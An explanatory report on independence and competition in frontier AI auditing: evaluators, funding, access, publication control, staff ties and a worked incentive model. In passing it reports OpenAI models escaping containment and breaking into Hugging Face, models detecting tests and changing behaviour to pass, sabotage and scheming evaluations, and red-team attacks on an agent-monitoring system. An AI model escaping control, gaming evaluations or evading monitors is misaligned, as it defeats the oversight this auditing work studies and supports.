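# Independence and Competition in AI Auditing

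## Who audits AI models, and who asks for the audits?

AI auditing is the examination of an AI model, or of the company behind it, by an outside organisation that reports what it finds. It matters most for OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Governments, customers and insurers want to know whether such a model could also help someone make a weapon, or could break into a network without being asked to. The developer, which trains and sells the model, holds nearly all the evidence and profits from a reassuring answer.

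For several years, a few small organisations audited AI models in what CNBC (2026) called a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry. The industry turned to them for help in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. In September, an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly and called for a pause in development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay asking the industry to slow down and promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea.

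### Three jobs under one name

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The evaluator typically gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a report; evaluations may supply part of its evidence. Assurance is the broader work of giving others justified confidence in a system, whether by evaluation, audit or certification. People use these terms loosely. In a pledge at the White House in September 2026, for example, the big developers promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

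*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of the work. It defines auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to run policy research at OpenAI and now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026. His co-authors include staff of several organisations that evaluate models for a living, so the paper's call for many more audits comes partly from people who would carry them out. The definition is still a good one, but it combines at least three jobs, and much of the confusion about AI auditing comes from mistaking one for another.

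Most existing work measures a model. In February 2026 Apollo Research, a firm with offices in London and San Francisco, tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex for strategic deception and sabotage. The model achieved near-perfect scores on tasks that measure the ability to sabotage AI research, and outperformed the human baselines, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. These results don't settle whether OpenAI should have released the model, or with what safeguards. It is also hard to make results informative outside the settings of the test, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass.

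Most large developers have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A compliance auditor takes the framework as given and checks whether the company followed it, for example whether it ran the tests before release and whether the required person signed off. Like financial auditing, this work relies more on records and interviews than on experiments, and a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily.

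Someone therefore also has to judge whether the framework is good enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, makes this a separate duty and assigns it to a separate kind of body. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, the standard is whether mitigation is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Auditors can't determine this from benchmarks alone, because it depends on a judgment about how much danger is worth accepting for how much benefit. Two competent auditors could disagree about the same test results.

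The closest current example is a series of reviews by METR, a Californian non-profit, of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers from its own models. METR's *Updates* page lists five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reviews, METR examines the developer's argument as well as the model, but it has no power to reject the argument and no agreed standard for judging it.

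The value of an audit also depends on how much the auditor must take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out any materially significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Even the best outside assessment of a frontier model in 2026 therefore depended to a fair degree on trusting the developer.

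### The suppliers

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, estimates that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. But Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in November 2024 that 524 firms supplied "AI assurance" in the UK alone, 84 of them specialists.

The two counts cover different kinds of work. A firm in the broad market might check a bank's lending model for bias, or help a hospital document how it uses a piece of software. The client owns or rents the system, wants the check, and can give the auditor what it needs. Testing a frontier model before its release takes staff who can draw out the model's full abilities, a lot of computing power, and the developer's consent. Very few of the 524 firms could start doing that work right away, so governments can't rely on them as spare capacity for frontier audits.

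The most prominent of the non-profits is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. The developer took part in 12 of them. The other three, done without the developer's help, covered models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which their Chinese makers release for anyone to download.

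Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. Its named supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models.

METR's funding has grown fast. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. These are not quite the same measure, since a commitment may take years to arrive as cash. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) had announced roughly $17 million from a single funding initiative, which is more than all the contributions METR reported for that year. The increase is still clear, though METR remains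 small, with fewer than 50 full-time staff.

Transluce and SecureBio are also non-profits. SecureBio evaluates what models can do in biology and tested OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. Transluce does research on AI systems, and its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard for disclosing the conditions under which they worked and any conflicts of interest.

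Apollo Research was a non-profit until January 2026, when it left its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it. It became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Apollo Research (2026) justified the change by arguing that a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its evaluations. Venture investors led by 50Y provided seed funding to build a product arm, while philanthropists continue to support its governance work and some of its research. One of the three seats on its board goes to a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission above other considerations.

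Apollo's priorities have also changed. It became known for testing models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), these evaluations were its second priority by May 2026, behind basic research into how scheming arises, because tests of today's models cannot reveal what the next generation will do. Meanwhile, its commercial team was selling Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents and blocks dangerous actions. Counting evaluators therefore overstates how much evaluation is available, since some of the best people in these organisations work on other things.

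Other specialist firms were commercial from the start. Vals AI, a start-up, builds benchmarks that measure how well models perform industry-specific tasks. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026. The company announced a $40 million funding round in August. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and sells a platform for it. OpenAI counts Irregular, a security company, among its outside cybersecurity testers. Investors clearly expect AI testing to make money, but much of that money is in advising business customers on which model to buy or securing the agents they have bought. Neither service requires telling a developer that its safety framework is too weak.

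Consultancies entered AI auditing late. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside the company to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work directly, and another part of Accenture already has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to companies. Accenture is a consultancy, although CNBC lists it under "accounting and auditing firms". Accounting firms, which audit the books of nearly every listed company, had no part in the embedded evaluations that Anthropic announced in September and OpenAI in November.

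Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. Their tests can find important flaws. In July 2025 CAISI identified two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's security measures at first made the flaws look useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to build a full attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

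But a government institute also depends on the developer for access. Before the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI could not properly test the final version of the model's safeguards. OpenAI reported that its own testers had confirmed a fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. AISI does not depend on sales to developers, which removes one source of pressure, but that independence did not give it the time or access it needed.

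### The buyers

"Buyer" is a slightly awkward word for this market because developers don't always pay for evaluations. Anthropic pays Accenture, but METR charges developers nothing. Every evaluator needs the developer's permission and the unreleased models, internal records and staff time that come with it.

Only a few companies can grant that, and all of them are much larger than the organisations that examine them. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported in March 2026 that the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai had estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together employed more than 11,000 people, 373 of them full-time on safety. Glass.ai worked from LinkedIn profiles and other public traces, and three of the four companies objected that the estimates were too low. By these estimates, the four companies average more than fifty times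 METR's staff. An evaluator of frontier models that falls out with a client has perhaps half a dozen others to turn to, while an accountant has thousands.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Apollo's mission director, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. His position at Apollo gives him some knowledge of the matter and some stake in it.

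OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invites outside assessments because they help to validate its safety claims, protect against blind spots and build public trust. The experts and former government evaluators who spoke to the Associated Press for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), however, thought that the two companies wanted to set the terms of their own oversight as midterm elections approached and they prepared to list on the stock market. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of existential danger draws attention away from military uses of AI that already kill people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for years.

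Both accounts can be true. For the auditing market, a company's motive matters less than how long it lasts, because a company that commissions audits to win trust can stop when trust is no longer scarce or when an audit reduces trust in the company.

The agreements of autumn 2026 show what developers ask for when they define the work themselves. On 16 November OpenAI signed up Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded work, for limited periods and with agreed restrictions on access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each firm's task. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will examine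 the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

All of this work is useful, though most of it is measurement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Accenture's brief at Anthropic, as the company has described it, also centres on safeguards and model behaviour. When the choice is theirs, developers have mostly ordered tests of their models and have been slower to order audits of their own practices.

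### Promises and duties

OpenAI linked its November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check this too. An independent committee of the board should receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes the problems.

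Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The National Law Review notes that it creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. It also doesn't define an independent auditor, set a standard for the tests, or require the results to be published. A company could hire a friendly consultant, keep the report private, and still claim to have kept its word. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

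The EU's AI Act does not require large developers to engage outside evaluators either, though it recommends that they do, according to NPR. Signing the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act is voluntary.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that, from 1 January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The law requires these audits every year. They cover compliance checking, which OpenAI left out of its November agreements. Evaluators with years of experience testing models will not necessarily be good at checking compliance, which gives accounting firms and consultancies an opening.

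In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets up a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems. The other creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bills. The laws deal mainly with the supply side of auditing, meaning who may present themselves as a qualified auditor.

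The FRONTIER Act would create much stronger demand for audits. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. A company with gross revenues above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over the preceding three years, would need an annual independent compliance audit and would have to publish a redacted report. A company with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also need a federally licensed IVO to judge continuously whether its framework and safeguards keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The IVO could demand unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Each violation of the audit or IVO duties would carry a penalty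 of up to $1 million a day for the developer.

The bill's sponsors seem unsure whether the market could support this, since they also want an annual report to Congress on the state of the IVO market and its independence from the AI industry. The bill would bar states from imposing new rules on frontier-model auditing, and Rep. Trahan's office names the Illinois law among the statutes this clause is aimed at. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in early December 2026. If it does not pass before the new Congress sits in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

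## How can an auditor come to depend on the company it examines?

An auditor depends on a company when the company can give or withhold something the auditor needs. Fees are the obvious example, but a developer can also withhold future contracts, access to an unreleased model, permission to publish, or help from the employees who know where the problems are. Dependence on any of these can distort a finding even if nobody lies. For example, the auditor may drop a line of inquiry, accept a weak explanation, or change "inadequate" in the first draft to "could be stronger".

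### When silence pays

The standard explanation comes from Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar who wrote in 1981 about the auditors of company accounts. A new auditor spends heavily in its first year learning the client's business, and changing auditors is inconvenient for the client, so in later years the existing auditor can charge somewhat more than its costs. DeAngelo argued that the client has power over the auditor because the auditor would lose those future profits if the client left.

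A simple inequality captures the argument. Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault. Let q be the chance that reporting the fault costs the auditor its client, and R the future profit from that client. Let p be the chance that someone later discovers the concealment, and L the loss the auditor would then suffer through lawsuits, fines and the departure of other clients. On average, reporting costs qR and silence costs pL. An auditor that cares only about money therefore reports the fault only if

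qR < pL

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.5, R is $8 million, p is 0.05 and L is $40 million. Reporting then costs the auditor $4 million on average and silence costs $2 million, so the auditor loses less by staying silent. Reporting would cost less than silence if p, the chance of discovery, rose above 10%, or if L, the loss on discovery, rose above $80 million.

Now suppose the auditor also expects $12 million of profit from consulting for the same client, and would lose that business too. R rises to $20 million and the cost of reporting to $10 million. The chance of discovery would now have to exceed 25% for reporting to be more profitable than silence. A scandal might also cost the auditor the consulting work, which would raise L to $52 million, but at a 5% chance of discovery this adds only $600,000 to the cost of silence.

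Few auditors make this calculation, and many would report the fault even if they lost money by doing so. The inequality describes the pressure on them. In frontier AI, p is probably small, because the developer holds the models and the records, and few outsiders could discover that an auditor had kept quiet. It is even smaller when an auditor only softens its wording, because a leaked email could expose a suppressed test result, but nobody can prove that the auditor should have written "serious" instead of "notable". DeAngelo thought that a large audit firm's other clients would help to keep it honest, since a scandal would drive many of them away. An AI evaluator with half a dozen possible clients has much less of this incentive to be honest.

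### Fees and other business

Accenture's Faculty is the clearest case of an evaluator paid by the developer it examines. Its staff will have access comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic would prefer government or pooled funding in the long run. The deal is not exclusive for either company.

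Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes the money as building capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture describes it more loosely as investment in AI safety. Neither describes it as a fee or gives a price for the evaluations. Even if Anthropic paid its whole $1 billion to Accenture in fees, that would be about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could therefore lose Anthropic as an audit client with little effect on its revenue. The people at Faculty who run the project might be more reluctant to lose it, since their careers depend on it far more than Accenture's results do.

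The greater pressure probably comes from Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Claude, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. Accenture makes money by helping large companies install Claude, so if Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, the finding would hurt Anthropic and also make Accenture's own services harder to sell. Accenture's profit from these services corresponds to the consulting profit in the worked example, and it could easily be larger than the profit from evaluation.

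Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Its business therefore doesn't depend on Claude alone, but it benefits if companies believe that frontier models are safe to buy. Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, because a firm that installs AI for companies knows how they use it. That may well be true, but it doesn't reduce Accenture's conflict of interest.

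OpenAI's general policy, as the marketing company Stan Ventures summarises it, is to compensate outside assessors with money or subsidised computing, and never to make payment depend on whether the results are favourable. This removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but it does not change R, because OpenAI still decides whom to hire next time.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a commercial service than to an audit. Zvi Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

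### Selection and renewal

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and the agreements of autumn 2026 leave some of the most interesting work for later. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI for its first assessment. The two intend to add about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would see additional models and learn how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second, broader METR assessment of its monitoring systems, but the two have yet to settle its scope.

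There are good reasons to start with a small job. A developer can't sensibly share its most valuable secrets with people it has never worked with, and an evaluator needs time to learn how the company's systems fit together. But the first job then becomes a trial for the second, and the evaluator can see this without being told. The more it wants the second job, the larger R becomes.

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes how Anthropic is turning the sequence into a formal scheme with three tiers. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, and only METR has reached it. SecureBio, a biosecurity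 non-profit, is on the lowest tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after that review, so SecureBio is judging the work of the company that decides whether it moves up a tier.

A developer can also influence which individuals assess it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams. The article discloses that the magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI. Approval may serve a legitimate purpose, since companies routinely check visitors who will handle secrets, but it would also let a developer reject the researcher who had caused it the most trouble in the previous assessment.

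### Access

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR the best terms that any evaluator has publicly secured. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. That comparison is generous, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank can't send its inspectors away.

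OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Under the November agreements, Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's proposal, a broad survey of misbehaviour.

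Only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a private worry is unlikely to raise it. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they may ask to speak to more employees.

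Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, wrote that he had watched outside auditors haggle with the company over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all after Altman's public promise, and that nobody had a good answer.

Restrictions like these can lead an honest auditor to the wrong conclusion. Finding no sign of covert sabotage is much weaker evidence that none occurred if the developer chose which records the auditor could search. The auditor can list what it did not see, as Apollo plans to do, but readers, and often the auditor itself, will have trouble judging how much the gaps matter.

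An auditor's findings can depend on whether the company grants a little extra access, as they did in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research had arranged to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters reports that they ended up with six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have had to write their report from the incomplete set. There was also far too much material for them to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, the agents' outputs often lacked key details or were wrong.

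METR and Redwood then disclosed, as evaluators rarely do, that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. The admission is still the best direct evidence that dependence on access can affect what an evaluator writes. The loss they feared was also larger than one client. A harsh report on OpenAI might have led other companies to refuse them access, so R for an evaluator in that position covers most of the market.

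Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In September, evaluators asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation in a public letter that more than 200 researchers signed.

### Control over publication

Amodei said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory would carry its secrets to another. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work, which would probably discourage people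 from speaking freely to them.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

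In an agreement with METR later the same week, Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. This is a large improvement on the terms METR had accepted from OpenAI months earlier. METR (2026) disclosed in its June summary of an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. A security team might have good reason to check a document for secrets, but a communications team also has to protect the company's image.

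Apollo's agreement with OpenAI falls between the two. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded models for subversion and the other on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

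The attestation rule gives OpenAI a good deal of control over how much readers can rely on its employees' testimony. The right to disclose a refusal is a real safeguard, though, because readers will wonder why the company would not confirm a statement. But Transluce will not be able to share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which can be more capable than any the public has seen.

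Disputes over redaction are hard to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and a sign of danger. METR faced this problem in its report of 5 November 2026, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked with internal data and employee interviews for about 11 weeks and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for most of the change. Explaining how the speed-up works would help the public judge the risk, but it would also help Anthropic's competitors.

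Anthropic redacted much of this explanation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in a statement that the redactions make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was describing. This argument is serious, but Anthropic also had an obvious commercial interest in making it. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell how many of the redactions it justifies.

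METR acknowledged that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal, according to a German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Heavy redaction lowers p in the inequality, because outsiders can't find a mistake or a whitewash in evidence they never see. McCandlish said that this project began well before the embedded evaluations and is separate from them, so the report does not show how Anthropic will use its narrower redaction rights under the new agreement.

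### Staff ties

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer profits if a report reassures investors. One who hopes to work there has a reason not to offend people at the company. An organisation's individual staff can have these ties even if the organisation refuses all payment.

The field is small, so people commonly move between AI developers and auditors. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models when Korbak was at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni was at Apollo, and both later joined OpenAI. Former employees of a developer know which questions to ask, and some left because they had lost confidence in the company. Having worked at a developer is therefore weak evidence of bias for or against it. A former employee who still holds shares in the company has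 a more straightforward conflict of interest.

Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees, whom the developer can dismiss. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

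The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes Korbak's account. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job, and he believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

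OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what the three described in their letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI did not say publicly what the breach was, citing its practice of keeping employment matters private.

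Outsiders can't determine who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate and the company punished a genuine breach, its remaining employees still don't know exactly what they may tell evaluators, so their safest course is to say less. An evaluator could lose a lot of information this way without knowing it. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the affair as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but the November programme also introduced the lists of pre-approved staff.

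### Are unpaid evaluators independent?

METR does not charge developers, and Anthropic said in September that METR would pay for a pilot embedded evaluation itself. R therefore includes no fee, which removes the most familiar reason to distrust an auditor.

It doesn't reduce R to zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for use. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so their value to it goes beyond the evaluations. More importantly, a non-profit can care as much about access as a firm cares about profit. METR exists to inform the public about what happens inside AI companies. If those companies shut it out, it could still test public models, but it would be much less useful and probably less attractive to donors.

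Refusing payment does not answer the objection about social ties either. METR's staff and the developers' safety teams read the same papers, worry about the same dangers and in some cases used to have the same employer. An evaluator who likes and respects a developer's staff may accept their explanations too readily. This risk is plausible, but it is difficult to separate from the trust that persuades developers to let evaluators see their files.

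METR's record is a better test of its independence than its funding is. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR released an updated review beside the original, with an appendix on how the two differed. On 5 November, when Anthropic was days away from selling its shares to the public, METR published a review of the company's August risk report alongside its own report on acceleration. It found that the risk report understated how fast progress was accelerating. An evaluator eager to please Anthropic would have published at another time or softened the criticism.

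OpenAI has had similar treatment. METR and Redwood published the Hugging Face report in late August. On 22 October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI signed another agreement with METR less than four weeks later.

So far, METR has not lost access because of its criticism. Three months after the critical May review, Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to sensitive data, and later gave them desks. For METR, q seems to be low. This may be partly because developers needed METR unusually badly in 2026, when dropping the best-known evaluator would have made headlines. METR's donors had also just made large new commitments, so it could afford to lose a client. A small evaluator with little money and no public profile has neither protection,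 so its unpaid work might be much easier to influence.

The record is also limited to what METR published, so it doesn't show which questions METR chose not to press. The admission about the Hugging Face report suggests that there were some. On balance, METR seems to be substantially independent in its conclusions but still dependent on developers for the evidence behind them.

### Whom does evaluation serve?

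An evaluator with none of the ties described so far could still help the developer more than it helps the public. Outside testers, sometimes working for free, find faults that the company can repair before they embarrass it. They also lend the company credibility. OpenAI, for example, can point to its assessors when it says it is keeping its commitments under the White House accord. Reuters notes that AI companies pitch external evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing its development. None of the 2026 agreements is known to let an evaluator delay a release, and the developer decides what to do about any faults it has not repaired.

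Some of this is less damaging than it sounds. If METR finds a flaw in a monitoring system and OpenAI fixes it, people outside OpenAI are safer too. Some of the findings have also been unwelcome. Korbak credits the METR and Redwood investigation with revealing the scale of the Hugging Face incident. METR's November report alarmed many in the field, and some have called for regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. A company that wanted only praise would not have commissioned either piece of work, or at least would not commission more after seeing the results.

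But both of those reports examined what a developer was doing internally, and OpenAI's November agreements tend to cover narrower technical questions. The argument is strongest against that narrower work, especially Goodfire's. It is weaker where an evaluator can publish a finding the company dislikes and someone else, such as a legislator, an insurer or a large customer, can act on it. If no one else can act on it, even a fully independent report leaves the company that sells the model to decide what to do.

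## What would it take to separate evaluation from the sale of models?

Separation means rules that keep the people who judge a model apart from the people who profit from selling it. These rules can cover who employs the evaluator, its fees, shares and side business, and where its staff used to work and hope to work next. The options range from a separate team inside the developer, which is the weakest, to an outside body allowed only to evaluate, which is the strongest. A stronger rule doesn't necessarily include the weaker ones. For example, an outside body with no other business could still employ someone who owned shares in OpenAI.

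### A separate team inside the developer

A developer can have a model checked by staff who did not build it and who don't report to the product managers. Brundage and colleagues consider such internal audit teams too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance on their own.

The United States has tried a stronger version in aviation, where the inside team acts for a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new airliner design, and it has long let selected employees of the manufacturers do much of the checking on its behalf. FAA engineers used to appoint these employees individually and deal with them directly. In 2009 Boeing moved to Organization Designation Authorization, under which the FAA authorises the company as a whole. Boeing then chose which of its engineers would act for the FAA, and it paid and managed them. An FAA office of a few dozen people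 supervised Boeing's unit, which had about 1,500 members.

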